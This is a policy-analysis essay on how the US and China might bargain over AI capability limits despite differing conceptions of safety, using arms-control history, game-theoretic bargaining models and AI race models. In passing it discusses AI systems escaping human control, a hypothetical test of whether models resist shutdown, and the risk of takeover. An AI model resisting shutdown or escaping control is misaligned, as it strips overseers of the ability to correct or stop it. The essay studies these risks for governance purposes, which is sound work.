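# Bargaining over AI capability limits when the parties disagree about what is safe

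## Arms control, stability and the different meanings of AI safety

An AI capability limit is an agreed ceiling or ban on what AI systems can do, or on the inputs used to build them. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no agreement on such limits, but researchers have begun to draft possible ones. One draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the two countries lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans. It is motivated by the worry that humans could lose control of AI, with systems acting against their operators' intentions and nobody able to correct or stop them.

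Suppose a mediator proposes an agreement under which neither of two governments may train a model with more than a fixed amount of computing power. One government fears losing control of AI and would accept the limit even if it slowed economic growth. The other fears falling behind and thinks loss of control is unlikely. It might still sign if the limit would hold its rival back, or refuse if the limit would preserve its rival's lead. Even if both are willing to sign, they will probably disagree about how low to set the limit, when to lift it and how much inspection to accept. The question is whether such governments can still agree on limits, step by step, and then keep to them.

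In June 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the Economic Club of New York that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us", and ranked that risk above safety and job losses (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He added that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead. A negotiator who believes this has a reason to avoid any limit that narrows the lead.

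### Arms control and strategic stability

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Early theorists of "arms control" used the phrase to mean more than getting rid of weapons. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the most widely used definition in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*, and Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reprints it alongside forgotten alternatives. Schelling and Halperin observed that a state's military relation with a potential enemy is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides want to avoid a war that neither wants, to hold down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes. Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies for those ends.

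The definition requires neither friendship nor fewer weapons. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, expressly allows that armaments might not fall. Schelling (1960) had already gone further in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, arguing that a weapon that can only destroy cities in reprisal may be safer than one that can destroy the enemy's missiles, because the city-destroying weapon gives neither side a reason to shoot first.

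Donald Brennan, who edited a 1961 collection of essays on arms control, proposed a different standard, that a control should remove more hazard than it introduces. This is a sensible test for AI limits, but it is hard to apply jointly because governments can dispute both how much hazard a limit removes and how much it introduces. Henry Kissinger, writing in the same collection, thought the primary goal of any scheme must be stability.

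Strategic stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more arms. The first part is called crisis stability. If each side parks all its bombers at three known airfields, whoever attacks first can destroy the other's whole force on the ground. In a crisis, even a government that doesn't want war then has a reason to attack early if it suspects the other is about to. If both sides move their weapons to submarines that nobody can find, most of that reason disappears.

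Arms-race stability concerns whether one side's weapons-building leads the other to build more over time. If one side installs missile interceptors, and the other responds with more missiles, so that the first needs more interceptors, the arrangement is unstable even if neither side is tempted to fire. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre cite both this kind of buildup and the temptation to fire as reasons states have wanted to restrict anti-missile systems and nuclear weapons in space.

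AI could disturb both kinds of stability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the worry that advanced AI might locate an adversary's submarines and mobile launchers, or make a leak-proof missile defence possible. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues note that a mistaken fear of a first strike can still make a state quick to attack. They add that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting". Two governments looking at the same laboratories may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and each may conclude that it would win.

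An AI race adds loss of control to the familiar dangers of being overtaken and of stumbling into war. Loss of control differs from the other two because it threatens the winner of the race as well as the loser. A government that does not believe in this danger will see a limit on AI capabilities mostly as a move in the contest with its rival.

### Four conceptions of safety

A party's conception of safety is its view of which outcomes count as dangerous, what causes them and how likely they are. Four conceptions matter most for a bargain over AI:

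- Preventing loss of control. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI might soon surpass humanity and threaten its survival, as Dong (2025) recounts in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*.
- Keeping dangerous tools from non-state actors. Chinese standards bodies warned in September 2025 that terrorists might use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*.
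- Protecting political order and the regime. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, put violations of "core socialist values" at the top of a list of 31 AI risks, as China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes.
- Preventing a rival's dominance. Bessent's remark in New York is an example. So is a US congressional commission's call in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build human-level AI first.

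A government can hold several of these meanings of safety at once. The warning about terrorists comes from the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published by two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration. The framework covers nearly thirty risks and also calls for human control at critical stages and "circuit breakers" in extreme situations. The same regulator's standards on generated content require developers to test their models against at least 2,000 questions, refreshed monthly. A drafting body helped write sample questions that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

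Sheehan and Singer take this as a sign of growing attention to catastrophic risk, while China Media Project cautions against assuming that Beijing shares the West's concerns. For now, the law supports that caution, because Framework 2.0 is guidance, whereas a developer must satisfy the regulator's content rules before it can legally launch a model in China. Still, a bargain over loss of control is possible even if the other side ranks other dangers higher, as long as it cares enough about this one to give something up to reduce it.

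Language adds another difficulty because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "not all *anquan* is the same"), distinguishes safety, which concerns harm a system does to its surroundings, from security, which concerns harm to the system from outside threats. A self-driving car that misreads the road has a safety problem, and one that a hacker takes over has a security problem, but Chinese calls both *anquan* risks. Zhao proposes a separate word, *anbao*, for "security". *Anquan* also has a broader political meaning in "comprehensive national security", whose primary goal, according to Decoding China's *Security*, is to protect the Communist Party's hold on power.

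English speakers also use "safety" and "security" loosely. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) documents this among researchers and officials, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Zhao is concerned with engineering documents, where an ambiguous term can hide missing evidence. In a treaty, the ambiguity might help at first, because two delegations could both promise to cooperate on *anquan* while one was thinking of runaway models and the other of subversive chatbots. They would discover the disagreement when one of them asked for an inspection.

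### Disagreements over facts, values and classification

Governments with different conceptions of safety can be at odds in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The parties may disagree about facts, especially how likely a disaster is. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports both Hinton's warnings and the view of experts who see little hard evidence of a threat to human existence. Evidence can in principle narrow this disagreement, which matters considerably for a treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states accepted international nuclear inspections, even though these limited their sovereignty, because they believed strongly in the danger. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war at one in three or higher.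 A government that thinks an AI catastrophe is far less likely than that will resist inspections it might otherwise have accepted.

The parties may disagree over values, meaning which outcomes matter and how much. Two governments could assign the same probability to every outcome and still disagree, because one dreads mass unemployment and the unrest that might follow while the other cares chiefly about rogue AI. Finke expects this kind of difference to divide states from any expert council they appoint to advise them. Experiments can't settle such a disagreement, but the parties can still reach a bargain if each concedes on the issues it cares less about.

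Disagreement over classification concerns whether a system is defensive or threatening. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into somebody else's network. In November 2026 Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said the best American defence was to keep American laboratories in front, as Folha de Pernambuco reported in *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. Officials in Beijing could easily see that lead as the threat. Missile defence divided strategists in much the same way during the Cold War, since a shield that protects one side's cities also weakens the other side's deterrent. Brennan disagreed with his colleagues about whether it was safe, even though they agreed on what arms control was for.

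Even safety research can be hard to classify. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This method improves both a model's behaviour and its performance. A treaty that exempted "safety work" from a limit might therefore exempt much capability progress too. Even if inspectors established what a laboratory was doing, the two governments could still disagree about its purpose.

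Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University, takes a more sceptical view, arguing that defining AI risk has itself become a field of competition. In Dong's account, American talk of dangerous "frontier models" makes Silicon Valley's companies indispensable partners in controlling them, while Chinese talk of safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. Dong offers this as an essayist's interpretation, does not test it, and grants that the dangers may be real however governments describe them. But the suspicion is reasonable, so negotiators cannot simply infer a government's beliefs from its speeches.

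### What an agreement can limit

An AI agreement could restrict at least five things. One is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Another is the stock of specialised chips that perform these calculations. States could also limit deployment, or who may run or release a finished model. They could forbid particular uses, such as letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, or limit measured abilities, for example by barring any model that passes a test of skill in weapons design.

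Measured abilities are closest to what people fear, but they are among the hardest to establish. Rendall and colleagues describe present assessments of AI capability as imprecise and often off target. Chips are less directly connected to the danger, but they are physical objects, and McNamara compares tracking them to tracking weapons-grade uranium. The choice between limiting abilities and limiting chips matters for verification, in which one party judges whether another is keeping an agreement. In several nuclear treaties, the superpowers relied on national technical means (their own satellites and sensors), but satellites cannot photograph software. Lamberth and Scharre therefore suggest intrusive inspections, or limits on either computing hardware or features that an outsider can see, such as a weapon's size and payload.

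The limit therefore applies to an observable quantity, such as the number of chips, that stands in for the danger. Police similarly measure the concentration of alcohol in a driver's blood because impairment is harder to prove at the roadside. Rivals can also count chips together without agreeing on why the chips matter. A limit set well below the dangerous level gives them time to react to a breakout, in which one party secretly or suddenly exceeds the limit to gain an advantage.

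A limit on compute can become a poor proxy for a limit on AI capability. Finke points out that better data and algorithms would continue to improve AI under a fixed compute ceiling, so a ceiling that looked safe when the parties signed might not look safe some years later. Careless wording can also undermine a limit. Before the First World War, the European powers banned poison gas only when projectiles released it, and at Ypres in 1915 the German army released it from canisters instead. Inspection carries a risk too, because information that reassures a rival may also show it where to strike.

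Counting chips does not permanently resolve the disagreement over reasons either. The parties can apply a ceiling without agreeing on its purpose, but Finke argues that they also need to agree on the underlying danger to decide when it is safe to raise the ceiling.

### Narrow steps or a comprehensive settlement

Governments that disagree this much can try to settle everything in one agreement, or they can bargain incrementally, agreeing on a narrow measure first and leaving the disputed questions for later rounds or unresolved. The 2025 draft on superintelligence takes the comprehensive approach. It would stop the advance of capabilities, set up an executive council with the United States and China as its first members, and accommodate each state's efforts to check on the others. Linkage makes agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another, which pushes even modest talks towards a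 comprehensive agreement.

The smallest steps are confidence-building measures, which limit no capability. They are voluntary arrangements, such as hotlines or notifications, that reduce misunderstanding. War on the Rocks (2026) counts the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 as one of these measures, and traces how the American–Soviet hotline of 1963 led to permanent Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987. Lamberth and Scharre find a similar pattern in arms control proper, where restraints on one weapon have often prepared the way for restraints on a related one. Dong goes further and argues that a unified framework for AI risk is neither achievable nor necessary.

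That history supports small steps less than it first appears to. It took twenty-four years to get from the hotline to a pair of centres, and War on the Rocks warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. Lamberth and Scharre also conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, so an easy first agreement may be weak evidence that the parties can reach a second one that requires them to give up more. The pace a government prefers also depends on what it means by safety. A government that expects uncontrollable AI within a few years has little use for a process that needs decades, while one that mainly fears its rival will want to see the rival keep a small promise before risking its own position on a large one.

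## How bargaining works when the parties hold different beliefs

Governments that disagree about safety can still sign an agreement if each prefers it to having no agreement. Political scientists have analyzed this condition mainly for war, where the alternative to a deal is a fight that harms both sides. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when they could agree beforehand on the outcome the war would have produced and avoid the losses of fighting.

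In Fearon's illustration, two players can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either player can go to war instead. War costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less the $20). This $30 is the player's reservation value, which is what it expects to get without an agreement and therefore the least it will accept in one. Any split that gives each player more than $30 is better for both than fighting. These splits form the bargaining range, in which each player gets from $31 to $69.

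The same reasoning works for any odds. Suppose the prize is worth 1, A wins a war with probability *p*, and fighting does damage worth *a* to A and *b* to B. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. A will therefore accept any share above *p* − *a*, and B will let A have any share below *p* + *b*. This range is *a* + *b* wide, so the more damage fighting would do, the more room the two sides have for a deal. In an AI race, the risk of disaster can take the place of the damage from war.

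The result holds only if the parties can divide what they are bargaining over. Fearon thinks they usually can, if necessary by bringing in money or other issues, and mentions that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. A limit on AI should be fairly easy to divide, since negotiators can give the parties different quotas of computing power, or offer a trade concession in exchange for a lower quota.

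### Mutual optimism

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Fearon uses the $100 game to show why this might be so. If both players are certain they would win, each values war at $80 after the $20 cost of fighting, and no division of $100 gives both that much. A deal is also impossible if each player sees a 75% chance of winning, because each then values war at $55. At 65% each, the value falls to $45 and a deal becomes possible, even though their chances cannot add up to 130%. Mutual optimism removes the bargaining range only when it outweighs the cost of fighting.

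Japan and Russia in 1904 fit Blainey's pattern. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies. Russia believed it was much stronger, so it refused to make real concessions over Korea or Manchuria.

Fearon considers whether national pride or the difficulty of predicting a war could explain why two governments hold such incompatible beliefs. Neither explanation is fully rational under the strict definition he adopts from the economist John Harsanyi, under which two rational people with the same information must reach the same estimate. Two rational governments can then disagree only if one has private information that the other lacks.

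Fearon argues that two sides may fail to pool their private information and find a deal because each has reasons to mislead the other. A state that exaggerates its strength may get better terms, and one that reveals its war plans may lose the war. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A government that would back down also has reason to issue such a warning, so the listener can't tell from the words alone whether it is a bluff. A costly act, such as mobilising troops, is more convincing, but it can also bring on the war.

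*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that governments can keep much about their AI secret because satellites reveal far less about a rival's algorithms than about its data centres. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that the transparency an arms agreement needs can expose a state too much for it to sign.

### Whether rational rivals can agree to disagree

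Harsanyi's definition assumes a common prior, meaning that the parties would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann showed that if two rational people share a prior and their estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if the two have received different evidence. An estimate is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

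A known disagreement is itself evidence. If A and B are equally rational and started with the same prior beliefs, but learn that A puts the chance of an AI disaster at 30% and B puts it at 2%, each should wonder what the other has seen. Each then revises and announces a new estimate, which gives the other more evidence, until neither has reason to revise further.

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, used this kind of reasoning to argue against Blainey. They begin with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own result. If both then agree to play, the higher number wins, and each player pays a small fee. Alice would like to play if she has rolled a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob reasons the same way, so if he agrees to play he must have at least a 4, and Alice's 4 can at best tie. Both should therefore drop out with a 4. A willing opponent must then have a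 5 or a 6, so a 5 can at best tie, and players with a 5 should drop out too. The only players left have a 6, and they would tie with each other and lose the fee, so nobody plays, whatever they roll.

The general proof works the same way. If neither country could do better by changing its own choice in the situations where both choose to fight, each must expect at least as much from fighting, after costs, as from settling. Both know when war has broken out, so they can average their expectations over the same set of situations. When the two countries' averages are added together, their chances of winning must sum to 1, and so must their shares of any settlement. Both countries can therefore prefer war only if 1 is at least as large as 1 plus the costs of fighting, which is impossible. The theorem holds even for leaders who irrationally ignore unwelcome news.

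If the proof carried over to AI, mutual optimism could not keep two rational governments from agreeing on a limit, because a rival's willingness to race would make each reconsider its own optimism. But Fey and Ramsay prove the theorem only for games in which war happens if both sides choose it and either side can choose a settlement instead. The terms of that settlement also do not depend on how either side has behaved.

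### Why one side cannot impose a deal

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), a reply in the same journal, Slantchev and Tarar objected that a country cannot get peace just by choosing it if its opponent considers the terms worse than war. If it could, they remark in *Online Appendix for “Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War”* (2010), Saddam Hussein could have defeated the invasion of Iraq by declining to fight it. The appendix also shows that dropping either of Fey and Ramsay's two assumptions makes war possible in the model again.

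Slantchev and Tarar prefer a model in which one side makes an offer and the other accepts it or fights. Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is 100, war costs each side 10, and country S does not know whether country D is strong, with a 75% chance of winning, or weak, with a 25% chance. A strong D will accept nothing below 65, while a weak D will settle for 15. If S thinks the two equally likely, it can offer 65 and keep 35 for certain. If it offers 15 instead, it gets 85 if D is weak and 15 from a war if D is strong, an average of 50. The low offer is therefore better for S on average, but it leads to war if D is strong. In that war, both sides were optimistic, S because it saw a good chance that D was weak, and D because it knew it was strong.

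Fey and Ramsay anticipated this example. They argued that D's refusal would show that D is strong, so S would immediately regret its low offer and, with a "hot line", call back with a better one. Slantchev and Tarar answer that a permanent hot line would make S less generous, because if D could not fight until S gave up on talking, S could keep talking forever and concede nothing.

They also think the dice game is a poor guide to a crisis. Alice can decline to play and lose nothing, so her willingness to play is good evidence that she has a high number. A weak state in a crisis may threaten to fight because it hopes for concessions, so its opponent learns much less from the threat than Bob learns from Alice's willingness to play.

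An AI race resembles Slantchev and Tarar's model more closely than Fey and Ramsay's. One government's willingness to negotiate cannot keep a limit in force if the other trains whatever it likes. The terms on offer will also depend on each government's past behavior, such as how many chips it has bought. Optimism can therefore block a limit even between rational governments, although it need not. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) found that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war when either side can start one alone.

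### Private information and different priors

These models all assume a common prior. Alastair Smith and Allan Stam dropped that assumption in a 2004 article, *Bargaining and the Nature of War*. In their model, countries can hold different basic views of how the world works, so two countries could watch a new weapon perform in someone else's war and reach different conclusions about how it would perform in their own.

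Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object that attributing war to different priors explains very little. If education, culture and experience all count as information, it is hard to say what a difference in priors consists of. They compare this explanation to the claim that countries fight because they like to.

Fey and Ramsay also showed that a common prior allows more disagreement than Smith and Stam had supposed. In one example, two countries, A and B, start out agreeing but disagree after learning the same fact. Both first put the chance that A would win a war at one in three. A has narrowed the state of the world down to three possibilities, and B to a slightly different three. Both then learn how to recognise one particular possibility, which lets them rule it out. It was among B's three but not A's, so B's estimate rises to one in two while A's stays at one in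 three. However, Fey and Ramsay add that the countries' estimates will converge if they learn enough.

Different priors are harder to reconcile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and B have read all the same research, but A thinks an AI disaster is 30% likely and B thinks it is 2% likely. A new experiment then produces a result that both consider five times as likely if a disaster is coming as if one isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, A's estimate rises to 68% and B's to 9%. Both are more worried, but the gap between them has grown from 28 percentage points to 59. Strong enough evidence would eventually bring them together, but it might not arrive until the disaster itself. If A and B also disagree about what the experiment means, further experiments may not help at all.

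A negotiator who thinks a disagreement comes from private information should try to get the evidence shared, for example through joint testing or an exchange of incident reports. If the disagreement seems to come from different priors, the negotiator should look instead for terms that both sides can accept without changing their minds. The disagreement over loss of control probably has both sources. Laboratories know things about their own models that outsiders don't, but experts who have read the same papers also differ widely.

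The two sources can be hard to tell apart even in theory. Fey and Ramsay proved that a model with different priors is equivalent to one in which the parties share a prior but process information imperfectly, and they call the choice between these models largely a matter of taste. The useful test for a negotiator is whether the other side changes its position when it sees the evidence.

### A worked example

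An invented example shows how much disagreement a deal can survive. Governments A and B can share a prize worth 100 if they keep to a limit on AI. If they race, the winner takes the whole prize and the loser gets nothing, unless there is a disaster, in which case both get nothing. To each government, racing is worth

(chance of winning) × (1 − chance of disaster) × 100.

A believes it would win with probability 0.7 and that the chance of disaster is 0.3. B puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 and the chance of disaster at 0.02. Racing is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.7 × 100 = 49 to A and 0.6 × 0.98 × 100 = 58.8 to B. The two governments would need a total of 107.8 to give up racing, but they have only 100 to share, so no deal can satisfy both.

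Now suppose B discovers that its chips are worse than it thought, and its estimated chance of winning falls to 0.4. Racing is then worth 39.2 to B, and the reservation values add up to 88.2, which leaves a bargaining range of 11.8. A deal can give A anything from 49 to 60.8. The two governments' estimates of the chance of disaster still differ by a factor of fifteen. They are also still a little too optimistic about winning, since their estimated chances add up to 1.1, but A's fear of disaster lowers the combined value of racing by more than this optimism raises it.

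The table adds two variations, in which one of the governments becomes more afraid.

| Beliefs | Value of racing to A | Value of racing to B | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.7 win, 0.3 disaster. B: 0.6 win, 0.02 disaster | 49 | 58.8 | None |
| B's chance of winning falls to 0.4 | 49 | 39.2 | 11.8 |
| B's chance of winning is 0.4, and A's estimate of disaster rises to 0.5 | 35 | 39.2 | 25.8 |
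| B's chance of winning is 0.4, and B's estimate of disaster rises to 0.3 | 49 | 28 | 23 |

When A's estimate of disaster rises to 0.5, the range of deals both governments would accept more than doubles, but only because A will now accept less. If the governments divide the gains from a deal evenly, A's share drops from 54.9 to 47.9. If B bargained harder, it could offer A barely more than 35, which A would still prefer to racing.

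A frightened government therefore has a reason to hide its fear, and its rival has a reason to avoid being persuaded of the danger. If B adopts A's original view of the danger, B's reservation value falls from 39.2 to 28, and its share under an even split falls from 45.1 to 39.5. B may resist A's evidence for that reason, and may also suspect that A has exaggerated the danger to get a better deal, much as Berlin suspected St Petersburg in 1914. A could prove its sincerity by halting its own riskiest projects, which a government that only wanted to slow its rival would be reluctant to do, but this would also show B how little A is willing to accept.

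The example simplifies harshly by treating disaster as no worse than losing the race, which few people who fear human extinction would accept. If disaster is worth −100 instead of 0, racing under the original beliefs is worth only 19 to A and 56.8 to B. A deal then becomes possible without any change in who expects to win, though A's bargaining position is very weak. The example also holds the chance of disaster fixed, but in models built for AI races it depends on how the parties run the race.

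### Agreeing on a limit for different reasons

Once B thinks it would probably lose, A and B can sign the same limit for quite different reasons. A wants to avoid disaster, while B wants a guaranteed share of a prize it might otherwise miss. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such bargains incompletely theorized agreements. He was thinking largely of judges, who may agree on how to decide a case without agreeing on the deeper theory that would justify the decision. Similarly, a duck hunter and a birdwatcher can both vote to protect a marsh.

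Parties can agree to a limit without agreeing on why it is needed. The bargaining range depends on how much each party values the limit and the alternative to it, whatever its reasons. Pressing for a shared rationale could even make agreement harder. If a preamble named loss of control as the main danger, it might commit one party to a view it doesn't hold, and that party might want something in return.

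Keeping the agreement is harder. Suppose A and B settle on shares of 55 and 45. Three years later B's chips have improved, and it again puts its chance of winning at 0.6. Racing is now worth 58.8 to B, so B no longer has a reason to stay in the agreement, although A still does. Renegotiation won't help, because the two reservation values again add up to more than 100. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, in which states cannot secure a bargain they would both prefer because one of them would have an incentive to break it. Better chips would have mattered less if B had signed because it feared disaster.

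An agreement that leaves out the reasons for its limits also causes trouble in unforeseen cases. When better algorithms let developers do more with the chips a ceiling allows, A will want to lower the ceiling, and B will reply that it agreed only to a number of chips. Judges who don't share a theory can settle such disputes case by case because the losing party has to obey the court, but governments have no such court above them. The agreement therefore needs very exact wording, and probably a date on which both sides must decide whether to renew it.

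### Turning the disagreement into a bet

Sunstein's kind of agreement sets the dispute aside, while a contingent contract uses it by tying the terms to a future event whose probability the parties estimate differently. An author who expects a bestseller and a publisher who doesn't can settle on a small advance and a high royalty, and both will think they have done well.

In the original case, B puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and no deal exists. Now suppose the proposed limit still permits smaller models, and independent testers will check whether any of these resists shutdown. A thinks the testers will find such a model with probability 0.3, and B thinks they will with probability 0.02. The governments divide the prize into 42.5 for A and 57.5 for B, and agree that B will give A 30 from its share if the testers find a model that resists shutdown, while A will give B 3 if they don't.

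A expects to gain 0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 3 = 6.9 from this bet, and B expects to gain 0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 30 = 2.34. The whole package is worth 49.4 to A and about 59.8 to B, slightly more than each expects from racing. The governments can now reach a deal that wasn't possible before, but only because they disagree.

Whoever loses the bet would rather race than honor it. If the testers find nothing, A keeps only 39.5 by honoring the bet, while racing is worth at least 49 to it, and more if the result lowers its estimate of disaster. If the testers do find something, B keeps only 27.5, while racing is worth 42 to it even if it raises its estimate of disaster to 0.3. The governments could deposit the stakes beforehand, perhaps by storing chips in a neutral country, but they would have to trust that country to hold on to them. A bet is safer as an addition to a limit that both parties already prefer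 to racing, because they can then keep the stakes small enough for the loser to stay.

The bet also has to be on an event that both governments can observe and that neither can easily cause or conceal. A bet on the disaster itself is useless if nobody survives to collect. A bet on test results gives B a reason to argue for easy tests and A a reason to argue for impossible ones.

A bet also makes sense only for some disagreements. Fey and Ramsay relate their proof to economists' no-trade theorems and cite *Don't Bet on It*, a 1983 article by James Sebenius and John Geanakoplos. If two rational people share a prior, it cannot be common knowledge between them that both expect to gain from a bet, for much the same reason that Alice and Bob never play their game. Slantchev and Tarar's objection has less force here, because either government can decline a bet.

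If B eagerly offers long odds against a dangerous model appearing, A should ask whether B has already run the tests. If both have seen the same evidence and disagree because their priors differ, A learns nothing new from B's offer, and each can reasonably expect to profit. A would be wise to insist on exchanging test results before saying how much it will bet.

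## Models of an AI race in which states fear disaster unequally

In models of AI races, a government that skips safety work moves faster but makes disaster more likely for both itself and its rival. Whether it does the safety work depends on how much it fears disaster and how far ahead or behind it is. In most of these models, both governments fear disaster equally, and some of the results change when one fears it more than the other.

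### When a pause is in a state's interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a state could rationally stop developing superintelligence while its rival might carry on, if losing control of the AI would be bad enough. They are replying to critics of a moratorium, who argue that no state could rationally do so. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Pausing is slower but completely safe, while a state that races is faster but, if it wins, has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI it has built.

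A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses to a rival that keeps control of its AI. *W* is the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0, if the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, if the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −*C*. *C* can be greater than 1, so a disaster can harm a state more than a safe win would benefit it.

Suppose a state expects its rival to pause. Racing would improve its chance of winning but expose it to the 15% risk, so it will pause too only if *C* is at least

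*W* × *r* × (1 − e⁻ᵇ) ÷ *q* − 1.

Here *r* is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, *q* is the 15% risk, and *b* measures the speed gained by racing. If the state expects its rival to race, it will pause only if *C* is at least

*W* × *r* × (1 − *q*) × (eᵇ − 1) ÷ *q* − 1.

With a winner-takes-all prize (*W* = 1) and little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, *b* is 1.5. A state then matches a rival's pause if *C* is above about 5.2*r* − 1, and pauses alone if *C* is above about 19.7*r* − 1.

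For two evenly matched states, *r* is 0.5 and these thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. If *C* is below 1.6, both states race whatever they expect of each other, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause (Trust). Above 8.9, both pause whatever they expect of each other (Safe Harmony). Cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the bottom threshold to about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about how to build superintelligence does the same, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins.

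### The front-runner and the laggard

The remaining world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. Suppose the front-runner has a 90% chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and *C* is 3. The front-runner pauses even if the laggard races, because it would rather let its chance of winning fall to 67% than race and add its own 15% risk of disaster. The laggard races because doing so against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%, and it has less to protect since it would probably lose anyway. Two evenly matched states with the same fear of disaster could have kept a mutual pause.

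Roussel and colleagues give both states the same *C* and the same 15% risk, and leave differing beliefs to future work. But each state's choice depends only on its own payoffs and what it expects its rival to do, so their formulas also work with a different risk estimate for each state. The table uses such estimates, with *C* = 3, a winner-takes-all prize and the same gain in speed throughout.

| Chances of winning if both make the same choice | Estimated risk of disaster from racing | Result |
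|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 15% and 15% | Both pause if each trusts the other |
| 50% and 50% | 30% and 5% | The state that estimates 5% races whatever the other does |
| Leader 90%, laggard 10% | 15% and 15% | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| Leader 90%, laggard 10% | Leader 30%, laggard 5% | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| Leader 90%, laggard 10% | Leader 5%, laggard 30% | Both pause if each trusts the other |

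Fear of disaster therefore makes a pause more likely when the laggard feels it than when the leader does. A leader gains little from cutting corners and will match a rival's pause even if it is only mildly worried, while a laggard needs a strong reason to give up its best chance of catching up. A front-runner that wants a pause can do more to bring it about by persuading its rival of the danger than by becoming more worried itself.

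*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the laggard's behaviour. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Fear of falling behind contributed to unsafe choices, but choices did not differ significantly between a maximum risk of 0.6 and one of 0.9. This is some evidence against any theory in which the size of the risk determines what the parties choose. However, both levels are far above most estimates of the risk from AI, and an unsafe choice raised only the chooser's own risk of a setback, whereas a loss of control would hurt both sides.

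The 15% figure is weak. Roussel and colleagues chose it as a reasonable value within the range of results from surveys of AI researchers, though it is not itself a survey result. Median forecasts of human extinction are around 5%, but in a survey of over 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31%. These surveys also asked about advanced AI in general, while the model requires an estimate of how much more dangerous racing is than pausing. Roussel and colleagues use the same 15% to set how much speed a racer gains, so they can't make racing more dangerous without also making it faster.

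They argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would bring a pause closer. Their evidence includes opinion polls, open letters from 2023 and Britain's AI safety summit that year. The polls are of Americans, and very little of the evidence concerns Beijing. American officials have not clearly followed public opinion either, since Bessent still ranked China's progress as a bigger concern than safety in 2026.

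### Racing as a problem of trust

The Trust world resembles the one described in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). They start from the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a rival would have reason to attack before the project finished. An AI able to defeat any army would also be catastrophic if it escaped control. Even if it didn't, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

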